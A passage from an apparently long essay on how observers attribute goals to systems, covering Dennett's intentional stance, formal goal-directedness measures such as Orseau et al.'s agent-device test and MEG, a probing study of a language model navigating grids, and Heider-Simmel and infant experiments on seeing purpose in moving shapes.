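Many philosophers think that a desire must be more than a pattern that predicts behaviour. If a desire makes someone act, it should be something in her that has effects, and a useful summary of her behaviour is at best evidence for it. Fred Dretske developed a view of this kind. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that, on his view, a belief is an inner state whose function is to indicate that certain conditions hold. It leads to action when the right motivational state, a desire, is also present.

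Dennett thinks this conflates two claims. The first is that people's behaviour has the pattern we describe in terms of belief and desire, which he regards as beyond serious doubt. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces that behaviour. He expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, but regards it as a scientific hypothesis that could have been false. He also holds that we first find that the intentional stance works for a system, and then interpret some of its inner states as representations because of how they guide its behaviour. We don't infer that it has beliefs from representations we find inside it.

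Dennett denies that his view leaves beliefs without effects. He observes that a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that what the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour or lettering does. He counts a belief as a cause if changing it changes what people do.

The example shows that beliefs can explain differences in behaviour, which is part of what Dretske wanted, but other facts about a system's inner workings may still matter. Two carts could make the same pushes in every situation even though one compares possible futures and the other looks up each push in a table. Dennett's test would give the same result for both.

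*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) bases attributions on a machine's internal states, but doesn't require representations to exist as separate physical parts. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) An observer who knows how the internal states change may interpret them as beliefs, true or false, if they change as Bayes's rule requires. She may also attribute a goal to the machine if its outputs are the best actions for that goal given those beliefs. Unlike Dennett's test, this one depends on the mechanism, but it is still permissive, since even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which it influences the world. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" only for a machine together with its interpretation.

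### How the three readings fare

By Dennett's test, the 2013 cart has the goal of an upright pole about as much as a thermostat has the goal of a warm room. The attribution is simple and predicts both the swing-up and the recovery from nudges. The test concerns what the cart does and would do, so it doesn't matter that no programmer wrote the goal down.

Under this test, a drive can be a goal like any other. A desire for many options is one more desire to attribute to a system, and the better attribution is the one that predicts more. Dennett says that a system really believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it, and desires presumably work the same way. On an ordinary track, the desire for an upright pole is the better attribution because it leads to the same predictions with far less work. Over a range of altered tracks and poles, a desire for options could become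 the better attribution, if someone first specifies which options count.

The view that the goal is in the observer's description is partly right. An observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance and how much error to tolerate, and more than one attribution may fit well. But the behaviour itself, such as whether the pole comes back up after the next nudge, doesn't depend on those choices.

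## Testing a goal description against a plain description

The descriptions "it wants the pole upright" and "it pushes in the direction the pole leans" predict most of the same pushes. To choose between them, an observer needs a way to score predictions and a penalty for complicated descriptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's informal comparison of stances into a calculation that includes both.

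### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a system in one of two ways. A device description is a rule that goes straight from what the system has sensed and done so far to the probability of each next action. An agent description gives a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for it. Each class contains many hypotheses, and each hypothesis u has a weight w, its probability before any evidence. The probability that the agent class gives to a record of behaviour is the weighted average

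P(record | agent) = Σ w(u) P(record | u),

and the device class works the same way. If the two classes start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

The weights can favour simple hypotheses. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight.

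A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. A network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, picks a move directly from the position on the board without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, but describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at go". A system can therefore be an agent on this approach without comparing possible futures.

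### Ten choices

In an invented example, a cart makes ten choices between left and right, and all ten are the ones that would serve a certain goal. Each of these choices has a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis, which allows for occasional errors, and 0.5 under the rival hypothesis that the cart tosses a fair coin. Each choice therefore favours the goal hypothesis by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and all ten together favour it by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

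The goal takes more words to state than the coin. If the difference is five bits, the odds fall by a factor of 32, to about 11 to 1. If the cart had made one choice that the goal does not recommend, the final odds would be only 1.2 to 1, and with two such choices the odds would favour the coin.

Now suppose a sceptic uses the 0/1 function built from these ten choices, which only redescribes them. It predicts every choice with certainty, so it beats the coin by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But specifying one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten two-way choices takes ten bits, so the penalty is also 1,024 and the odds are 1 to 1. With twenty choices, the goal hypothesis would be ahead by almost 4,000 to 1. The sceptic's function, extended to cover all twenty, would still be at 1 to 1, because each added choice doubles both its advantage over the coin and its penalty.

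A coin flip is a weak baseline, however. Suppose the rule "push towards the side the pole leans to" also gives each of the ten choices a probability of 0.9. If the rule takes five bits to state, the evidence favours neither description. If it takes three, the rule is favoured by 4 to 1, and further choices of the same kind can't change those odds. For the goal description to be favoured, the cart has to do something that the short rule predicts wrongly, such as swing up a hanging pole.

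### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that they moved up, down, left or right through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses assumed that the triangle responded only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. There were only four agent hypotheses, each with a different balloon as the goal and an unknown rate of error.

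The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigned to the moves. Lower is better, and a difference of 6.9 means that the class with the lower score assigned the moves about 1,000 times the probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
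| reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The long detour still counts as an agent's behaviour, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that getting there is strong evidence of agency. Switching balloons counts only if the agent hypotheses allow the goal to change. When each agent had to keep a single goal, the score was 92.1, and the device description scored better.

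The test narrowly classifies random movement as a device, but both classes score badly. Giving each direction a probability of a quarter every time would have scored 138.6, which is better than either. An occupancy cart in no danger pushes almost at random, so the test would reveal little about it in that situation.

These results depend on what is built into each description. The agent hypotheses include a map of the maze and a method for finding the shortest route, while the devices predict using only their own small tables. In the general version of the method, a device can be any program, so it can contain both the planning method and the goal. Such a device makes the same predictions as the agent description and is longer by at most the length of the planning method. The agent description's advantage therefore has a fixed limit, however long the record.

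Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that penalises devices for computing time as well as program length. They warn that if agents' planning time isn't penalised too, everything may start to look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function to compensate. This matters for the empowerment cart, whose short program simulates millions of steps. If only length counts, describing the cart as a device incurs a fairly small penalty. If time counts as well, "it keeps the pole up" becomes a much more attractive description. Dennett defends the intentional stance on the grounds that it saves calculation, so someone who follows him has a reason to penalise computing time.

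### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two classes with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The score measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming the system pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random.

The calculation needs a model of how something that pursues U would behave if it were not perfect. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that still achieves a given average utility. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With π_β for this policy, n for the number of actions and π for the system's actual policy, the score in their main setting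 is

MEG = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(action | state) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and goes towards it eight times in ten. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the model predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the model's prediction is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a prediction that gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

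The score is closely related to the odds in the ten-choice example. A system that follows a goal nine times in ten scores 0.37 per choice, or 3.68 over ten choices. e^3.68 is about 40, which gives the odds against the coin when nine of the ten choices fit the goal, before any penalty for complexity.

Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score, and no system can score above zero for something it can't affect. One drawback is that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would fix this.

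They tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. In one experiment, they made a good policy steadily more random. The score of the best utility function they could find over the squares fell from 26.1 when the policy erred one time in ten to 0.09 when it erred nine times in ten.

Another experiment kept the policy optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of trying when more policies succeed. The best utility function found by a neural network search still scored 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than its actual one predicted its behaviour better. With a single goal square, the search found only 34.3, less than the real reward's 37.8. The search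 can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

MEG doesn't penalise complexity. MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial redescriptions by choosing which variables the utility function may depend on. If the utility function may depend on the actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score, so they recommend leaving the actions out. That helps only when the remaining variables contain less information than the actions do.

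### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a whole range of possible goals. They imagine drawing a reward function at random and working out the best policy for it. A policy's score is

G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy),

so it is high if the policy is best for an unusually large share of rewards. A variant gives rewards to only a few states, on the grounds that such functions are simpler.

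The three-state machine described earlier is small enough for an exact calculation. Suppose states A, B and C each get a random reward between −1 and 1, and the goal is the highest total reward over a very long run. Only the choices in A and B matter, and a random policy makes each of the four possible pairs of choices a quarter of the time.

| Choice in A | Choice in B | Share of rewards for which this is best | G |
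|---|---|---|---|
| go to B | go to A | 5/12 | 1.67 |
| go to B | go to C | 2/12 | 0.67 |
| go to C | go to A | 2/12 | 0.67 |
| go to C | go to C | 3/12 | 1.00 |

The behaviour that the option-counting rule requires scores highest. It is best for more of the specific rewards than any other, even though the rule selects it only for keeping options open. Every behaviour in the table is best for some rewards that depend on the states alone, so leaving actions out of the rewards may not be enough to exclude trivial redescriptions.

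Xu and Rivera found the same tendency in 10,000 random machines with ten states and four actions. They trained a classifier to distinguish the best policies for random rewards from random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by how many other states could be reached from the ones it visited. Policies with high scores got stuck less and kept more states within reach. A cart that keeps its options open may therefore score well without pursuing any particular outcome, so the measure can't distinguish a drive from a goal.

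Xu and Rivera's method also failed one of their own tests. In a simulated taxi game, they changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but their classifiers rated the altered policy about as goal-directed as the original. They call the taxi results inconclusive. In a further experiment, they trained copies of a language model on either a few words of each text or all of them, and a classifier could identify from the models' internal states which training they had received. This shows that the two kinds of training had detectably different effects on the models, but not that one copy was more goal-directed than the other.

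### Three goals for one pole

On the usual track, "keep the pole upright", "stay alive" and "keep options open" can all predict a cart that balances its pole. More film of the same cart may not help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) divides an observer's uncertainty about a goal into two parts:

H(G | record) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | record),

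where G is the goal and Z is the behaviour it leads to in every situation that could arise. The last term shrinks as the record gets longer. The other, called goal-policy aliasing, does not, because it comes from different goals that lead to identical behaviour. If three equally likely goals all produce the same policy, an uncertainty of ln 3, or 1.10, remains for ever.

As shown earlier, the occupancy cart with β = 0 in its own objective in effect gets ln 5 points for each step it stays alive and loses points for departing from random pushes. MEG's model of an imperfect survivor makes exactly the same trade-off when its β is ln 5, if both use the same discount. MEG would therefore describe the dancing cart as wanting to survive but being a little careless about it. The error model of Orseau and colleagues, in which mistakes occur at a fixed rate whatever the danger, would fit much less well,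 as the earlier comparison of the two carts showed.

MacDermott and colleagues proved, however, that if actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variables, the best utility function over those variables scores at least as high as the best one over the outcome. In the cart's case, actions affect survival only through the pole's angle and the cart's position. So a utility function over survival can never score higher than the best one over angle and position, even if the program rewards only survival.

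To separate the three goals, an experimenter needs a situation in which they lead to different pushes. One way is to remove the angle limit and start with the pole hanging. A cart whose goal is an upright pole should raise it. A cart whose only goal is to stay alive no longer has a reason to, and neither, as explained earlier, does one that maximises action entropy. One that maximises empowerment will probably raise the pole. A milder test widens the limit from 36 to 60 degrees. The upright cart should keep the pole in the same narrow range, while the occupancy cart should let it swing further.

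Another test is to add a dangerous region with more actions. Suppose the right half of the track allows ten different forces instead of five, but on every step there the motor has a 0.5 per cent chance of burning out, which ends the run. At a discount of 0.98 per step, the survival cart, which gets one point per step alive, has an expected total of 50 points on the left and 40 on the right. An occupancy cart that pushes at random has an expected total of about 80 on the left and 92 on the right, if we ignore the other dangers. The occupancy cart should therefore choose the right half and the survival cart the left. The upright cart should also go left, because it can't hold up the pole once its motor burns out.

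| Change | Keep it upright | Stay alive | Keep options open |
|---|---|---|---|
| no angle limit, pole starts hanging | raises the pole | has no reason to raise it | depends on the measure of options |
| more forces on the right, with a risk of burning out | stays left | stays left | goes right under action entropy |
| the same five forces on the right, each listed twice, with the same risk | stays left | stays left | goes right under action entropy, left under empowerment |

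A few observations of this kind distinguish the hypotheses better than any amount of ordinary balancing. If one hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to what the cart does each time and its rival assigns 0.1, three independent observations favour the first by 729 to 1.

The experimenter has to let the cart recompute or relearn its policy after each change. A cart with a fixed policy will keep responding to the old dangers, so its behaviour shows only what its earlier circumstances taught it. MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG covers behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step. They suggest combining MEG with an earlier proposal by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. The trials with the pole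 apply the same idea.

### Cheese, stones and black holes

In one of their several objections to MEG, Rajcic and Søgaard consider the mouse's grid with no cheese in it. All strategies are then equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But under MEG's formula, if nothing the mouse does affects the cheese, the only model available is random choice, so every mouse scores zero for goal-directedness.

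Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem, because none of them is goal-directed at all. The example does show that a mouse scores zero both when it doesn't want cheese and when it has no chance of getting any. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe the score as a measure of evidence.

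A stone that craves cheese also has no choice of actions, so it too scores zero. In a third case, the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse again scores zero if utility depends only on where it ends up, but a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 if utility may depend on the route. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the problem is set up.

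Their objection about granularity, that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals, is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, a steady pole on the cart fits "upright", "within five degrees of upright" and "upright until the run ends". Trials can separate some of these goals. If the experimenter swaps the cheese for olives, a mouse that just wants to end its hunger may still come. But some distinctions will always be too fine for any available trial to test, and then only the prior can make one goal more probable than another. In the experiment with the enlarged goal, for example, the narrower goal scored higher although the real one was broader.

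When two mice each react to what they expect the other to do, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This limits the method's use for crowds and markets, but not for a single cart. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that systems can realise one goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable from the inside. But the experiment shows only that these classifiers failed to identify the task from the weights. A network's weights determine how it sorts any example, so if the tasks call for different answers, the weights contain enough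 information to tell them apart, and anyone can find out which task a network learned by running it on examples of both.

Finally, they argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any idea of cheese. The same goes for the cart, which works from four numbers without any idea of a pole. A trial such as replacing the cheese with yellow soap can help here too, but its result would be about the mouse and its surroundings together. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may still have practical value in suitable settings if users state the assumptions.

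### Looking inside as well

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. To tell these apart, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured what a language model is able to do and then how fully it uses that ability. A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what a system believes and judge its actions by those beliefs.

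GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, was given a text map of a grid and told to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. There were 3,000 runs, ten on each of ten grids of each kind. The model chose a best move every time on open floors but only 67 per cent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to the look of particular maps.

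Some of the trials resembled those proposed for the pole. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. "Reach the goal square" therefore describes the model well but not completely. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

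To read the model's beliefs, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to work out from its internal activity what each square contained. Before the model began to reason in writing, the best probe got about 75 per cent of squares right on some grid sizes, and it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. After the reasoning, accuracy dropped to about 60 per cent, but another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent.

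Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5 per cent of all moves were best on the decoded map, as were 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real map. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is tentative. On an open floor, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a random move would often count as correct on the decoded map. In mazes, where chance agreement is lower, only 37 per cent of the mistakes fitted the decoded map. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map, perhaps because the probes must assign a single position to something the model represents only vaguely.

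The fact that probes can read information in the model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to change where its map placed the goal or the model itself. Its choices changed only when they altered all layers of the network at once, and only at certain places in the text. Even so, the decoded maps limit which beliefs an observer can plausibly attribute to the model. An observer would have to find some sign inside the model that it believes one wrong step ruins everything before attributing that belief to it, as in McGregor and colleagues' proof.

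### The description language, the prior and the candidates

The length of a description depends on the language used. In the ten-choice example, the goal cost five bits. In a language without a word for "upright", it might take fifteen, and after ten choices the coin would be favoured by about 92 to 1. But the goal would be favoured by about 4 to 1 after twenty choices, and by about 1,400 to 1 after thirty. When two hypotheses predict different behaviour, enough evidence outweighs a difference in language.

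An observer could cheat by inventing a one-bit name for the ten choices the cart happened to make, much like calling Dennett's picture of bars "A". The sceptic's function would then beat the coin by 512 to 1. Fixing the language before the trial prevents this.

The prior matters most when the rival descriptions predict the same thing. If "keep it upright" and "stay alive" predict the same behaviour in every trial anyone can run, the trials won't change the relative odds the observer started with.

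The result also depends heavily on which candidate goals the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues considered four balloons as possible goals, so no agent hypothesis would have fitted a triangle that wanted to visit every corner of the maze, and the test might have classified it as a device. In the pole example, an observer who lists only "upright" and "random" will conclude that the cart wants the pole upright. Adding "stay alive", "keep options open" and "push towards the side on which the pole leans" to the list could change that conclusion even though the cart stays the same.

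## What the observer adds

An observer who watches shapes move on a screen usually thinks of goals first, and often of nothing else. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, used a film of about two and a half minutes to show how strong this tendency is. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel made it by moving cardboard cutouts a little between exposures.

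They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, mostly as people but in two cases as birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man fights a rival over a girl, chases her round a room, and breaks down the walls in a rage when the couple escape. The remaining woman described the film in geometric terms, with triangles entering rectangles, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

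A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and, unsurprisingly, they all did. They also agreed closely about what sort of people the shapes were. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection. A third group of 44 had the same instructions but saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner whom the disc has come to kill. In another, the disc is a child whose parents are quarrelling over it.

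Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own list of the film's scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. A story about a chase describes the film more briefly, so by Dennett's test the film contains a real pattern. But the purpose behind that pattern belonged to the people who moved the cardboard shapes, not to the shapes themselves.

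### What makes a movement look purposeful

Some of the cues are simple. When the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large one hit the small one. If the film runs backwards, the small triangle seems to hit the large one, because viewers treat whichever shape moves first as the cause. The shapes move by themselves, but the door moves only when a shape is touching it, so viewers always saw a shape moving the door. When two shapes move in file without touching, the one in front can seem to be leading or fleeing, and viewers decide which from the rest of the story. Similarly, Heider and Simmel note that a dog running behind a rabbit looks like a chase, while a small rabbit running behind a big one doesn't.

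Adults might see people in these shapes only because they have spent years watching people. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues therefore tested infants in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Csibra (2003) describes their 1995 experiment and a 1999 follow-up in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. Infants watched a ball repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach another ball, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test event the ball made the same jump, and in the other it went straight across.

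Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump than at the straight path. The straight path was the newer movement, so a preference for novelty would have had the opposite effect. The researchers concluded that the infants saw reaching the other ball as the goal and were surprised by the jump when nothing stood in the way.

Other infants saw the obstacle behind the ball from the start, so the jump served no purpose. They showed no such difference between the two test events, although the ball's movement was just as lively. Self-starting movement and changes of direction were not enough to make the infants expect a shortcut.

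One-year-olds can also work out a missing part of the scene. When a ball jumped behind a screen, they looked longer if removing the screen revealed no obstacle. In another scene, a small ball slipped through the gap between two barriers, and a large ball chasing it went around them. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still went around. Csibra reports that Wagner and Carey replicated the chase result.

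Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, asked whether a shape has to seem to move under its own power for infants to attribute a goal to it. They showed 42 twelve-month-olds a disc that another disc visibly knocked into the air. The disc always just cleared a column whose height changed from trial to trial. When the column was gone, infants again looked longer at the old arc than at a straight path. The evidence is modest, since a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred if infants had no preference. Csibra notes that infants still attribute goals more readily to things that move by themselves.

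Variety in the movement seems to help younger infants attribute goals. According to Biro and colleagues, 6.5-month-olds attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot that went round an obstacle, but not to a moving box. When Csibra repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes went left and sometimes right, even six-month-olds attributed a goal to it.

Later research supports the finding about detours. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at an unnecessary detour than at a direct approach. The data were 324 times as probable if infants expect efficient movement as if they don't (a Bayes factor of 324). Another experiment in the same series failed to show that infants understand helping as making things easier for somebody else, so the expectation about detours doesn't come with a full understanding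 of other people's purposes.

A related finding has held up less well. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported that 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead tended to copy her only if her hands had been free. They inferred that the infants had judged whether the odd method was necessary. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and got the opposite pattern. They concluded that distraction explains the copying better than reasoning does. Their result doesn't bear directly on the films of jumping balls, but it shows how a simpler cause can be mistaken for an understanding of goals.

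In the infant studies, the most important cue is that a movement changes to suit the obstacles in its way. This is close to the working definition of a goal, so people's readiness to see goals isn't arbitrary. But it can mislead them. An animator drew the path of every jumping ball, and no ball would have steered round an obstacle that the animator hadn't planned for.

### An animal, a tool and an object of interest

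Wissner-Gross and Freer introduced the three discs in their 2013 tool puzzle as an animal, a potential tool and an "object of interest", and put "play" in quotation marks when they described the large disc pushing the freed one about. They also gave the cart a role by presenting pole balancing as a standard model of walking on two legs. Inside Science claimed in a picture caption that the software "emulates the intelligent behavior required to walk upright or use tools".

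A commenter in the 2013 forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that people choose such labels only after they run the simulation and see where the discs end up. They then call the discs a hand, a tool and a piece of food so that the ending looks like something an intelligent creature would want. The commenter added that if a creature really worked this way, choosing what to maximise would take at least as much intelligence as maximising it.

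Wissner-Gross and Freer can answer the objection about timing. They based the tool puzzle on experiments with chimpanzees and crows, and the cooperation puzzle on experiments in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants pull a rope together. Only the small disc fitted the tube, so the layout made it a possible tool before the simulation began.

But a layout copied from an animal test doesn't show that the large disc hit the small one in order to free the disc in the tube. The paper's main text describes a success in each puzzle but doesn't give the number of runs or layouts tried. If a disc pushed at random would free the stuck disc in one run out of 20, someone who made 20 runs would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success to film. Nothing suggests that Wissner-Gross and Freer picked their films this way, but a reader would need to know about the failures too to rule it out.

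Viewers would probably assign similar roles even without the labels. The computed force acts only on the large disc, so that disc seems to move by itself, while the small disc moves only after a collision, rather like the door in Heider and Simmel's film. The timing of the collision makes viewers see a blow. The word "tool" adds the claim that the large disc hit the small one for the sake of what happened next. The science writer Ball (2013) implied this in an article for BBC Future, where the large disc "conspires" to hit the small one.

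The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. Ball objected to their criticism, but after looking further he decided that he might have been too hasty. By his account, they were mainly criticising claims that Wissner-Gross made outside the paper, especially in a video for his start-up, Entropica. The video compared the discs with real animals that use tools and cooperate, and included the claim that the software could make money by trading stocks "without being told to do so". Ball wondered whether the software had earned any real money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market.

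Ball still thought the paper itself was modest, but its claims are broader than that suggests. It describes the puzzles as apparently the first standard tests of animal cognition that a simple physical process has completed, and suggests a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross also hypothesised that these forces are a useful model "for explaining sophisticated intelligent behavior in human and nonhuman animals". Ball noted that this could mean either that the forces explain how real animals think or that they produce something similar, as a simple mechanical model can produce something that looks like walking.

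Davis told Ball that their disagreement partly reflected their disciplines. Physicists may like a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want a theory that explains or computes a great deal and care little about its length. Neither preference settles whether the disc has a goal. A system can be too limited to interest an AI researcher and still have a modest goal, as a thermostat does on Dennett's view.

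Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues are more guarded about their occupancy agents, saying that their behaviour looks goal-directed and playful "to the human eye". But they also call it dancing, hide-and-seek and altruism, names that suggest purposes just as "tool" does. In a later paper, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote drop the qualification and call the search for food goal-directed.

Some of these descriptions are easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm from the probabilities in the program that a hungry occupancy agent heads for food, regardless of how its behaviour looks on film. There is no comparable number for confirming that the cart is dancing rather than just swinging its pole.

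### Seeing too many goals

The experiments support only the claim that viewers see goals even where there are none. They do not show that the discs and the cart have no goals and that viewers supply them. Whether a particular cart has a goal depends on facts about the cart. Heider and Simmel set such questions aside because they wanted to know what produced an interpretation, not whether it was correct.

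Suppose viewers report purposeful behaviour in every film of something that has a goal, and also in 33 out of 34 films of things that have none. If a system has a 50 per cent chance of having a goal, a viewer's report of purpose raises that chance to only 50.7 per cent. The report is therefore nearly worthless as evidence for a goal, but it isn't evidence against one either.

How often viewers make mistaken reports depends on the film they watch. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a single film full of fights and chases, and *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many later researchers used the same one. Viewers would presumably tell fewer stories about villains and sweethearts after watching a stone roll down a hill. Infants' responses to a ball that jumped with no obstacle in its way also show that people don't treat all lively movement alike.

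Whether the cart rights a nudged pole doesn't depend on anyone's impression, so mistaken reports weaken the case for the cart having a goal only if that case rests on how the cart looks on film. Nobody can run the same test on Heider and Simmel's triangle, because its movements were complete before the audience saw them.

The experiments with viewers also give little support to Rajcic and Søgaard's view that goal-directedness depends on the observer. They show that viewers can be mistaken, which is possible only if there is something to be mistaken about. Anyone who holds the view needs Rajcic and Søgaard's other arguments, such as the one about narrow and broad goals.

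### A blind test for the discs

The infant experiments suggest a better way to test the tool puzzle. If the large disc hits the small one in order to free the stuck disc, it should stop doing so when the collision is no longer needed. An experimenter could make several changes:

| Change to the puzzle | If the disc hits the small one to free the stuck one | If the collision is a lucky accident |
|---|---|---|
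| the stuck disc starts outside the tube | goes straight to it | hits the small disc about as often as before |
| the tube is wide enough for the large disc | goes in itself | hits the small disc about as often as before |
| the nearest disc is too big for the tube, but one farther away fits | hits the one that fits | usually hits the nearest one |

The discs should carry numbers instead of names, and a program should choose the layouts at random from a list the experimenter wrote beforehand. Some runs would use the entropic force and others random pushes of the same average strength. Whoever scores the runs should not know which is which. A scoring rule such as "disc 3 has left the tube within a minute" leaves little room for interpretation.

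Before the first run, the experimenter should fix the horizon and the strength of the force, and predict in writing what the disc will do in each layout. Those predictions should come from the program used in the runs, because Kappen disputes that the formula in the paper produces the behaviour in the films. Every run then counts as evidence, including those in which nothing interesting happens.

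Suppose randomly pushed discs free the stuck disc 15 per cent of the time. If the entropic disc freed it in nine runs out of 20, that would be good evidence that the force makes a difference, since chance would produce nine or more successes in only about one in 800 sets of 20 runs. It wouldn't yet justify calling the small disc a tool. If the entropic disc knocked the small disc into the tube just as often when the stuck disc was already free, the viewer would have supplied the purpose.

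A second experiment could measure what the labels add. One group of viewers would watch films with the discs labelled "animal", "tool" and "object of interest", and another would watch the same films with the discs numbered. Some of the films would show randomly pushed discs. The experimenter would stop each film before the first collision and ask where the large disc will go. If the labels improve predictions for the entropic disc in the rearranged puzzles, they describe something about its behaviour. They add only an interpretation if they make viewers more confident without improving their predictions, or if they also lead viewers to predict tool use from the randomly pushed disc.

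## Goal, drive or by-product

Rearranging the discs can show whether the large disc frees the stuck one by accident. Even if it's no accident, freeing the stuck disc might be only a step towards having more ways to move, and so might keeping the pole upright. We need sharper definitions than the working ones to decide this.

### Cycling to work

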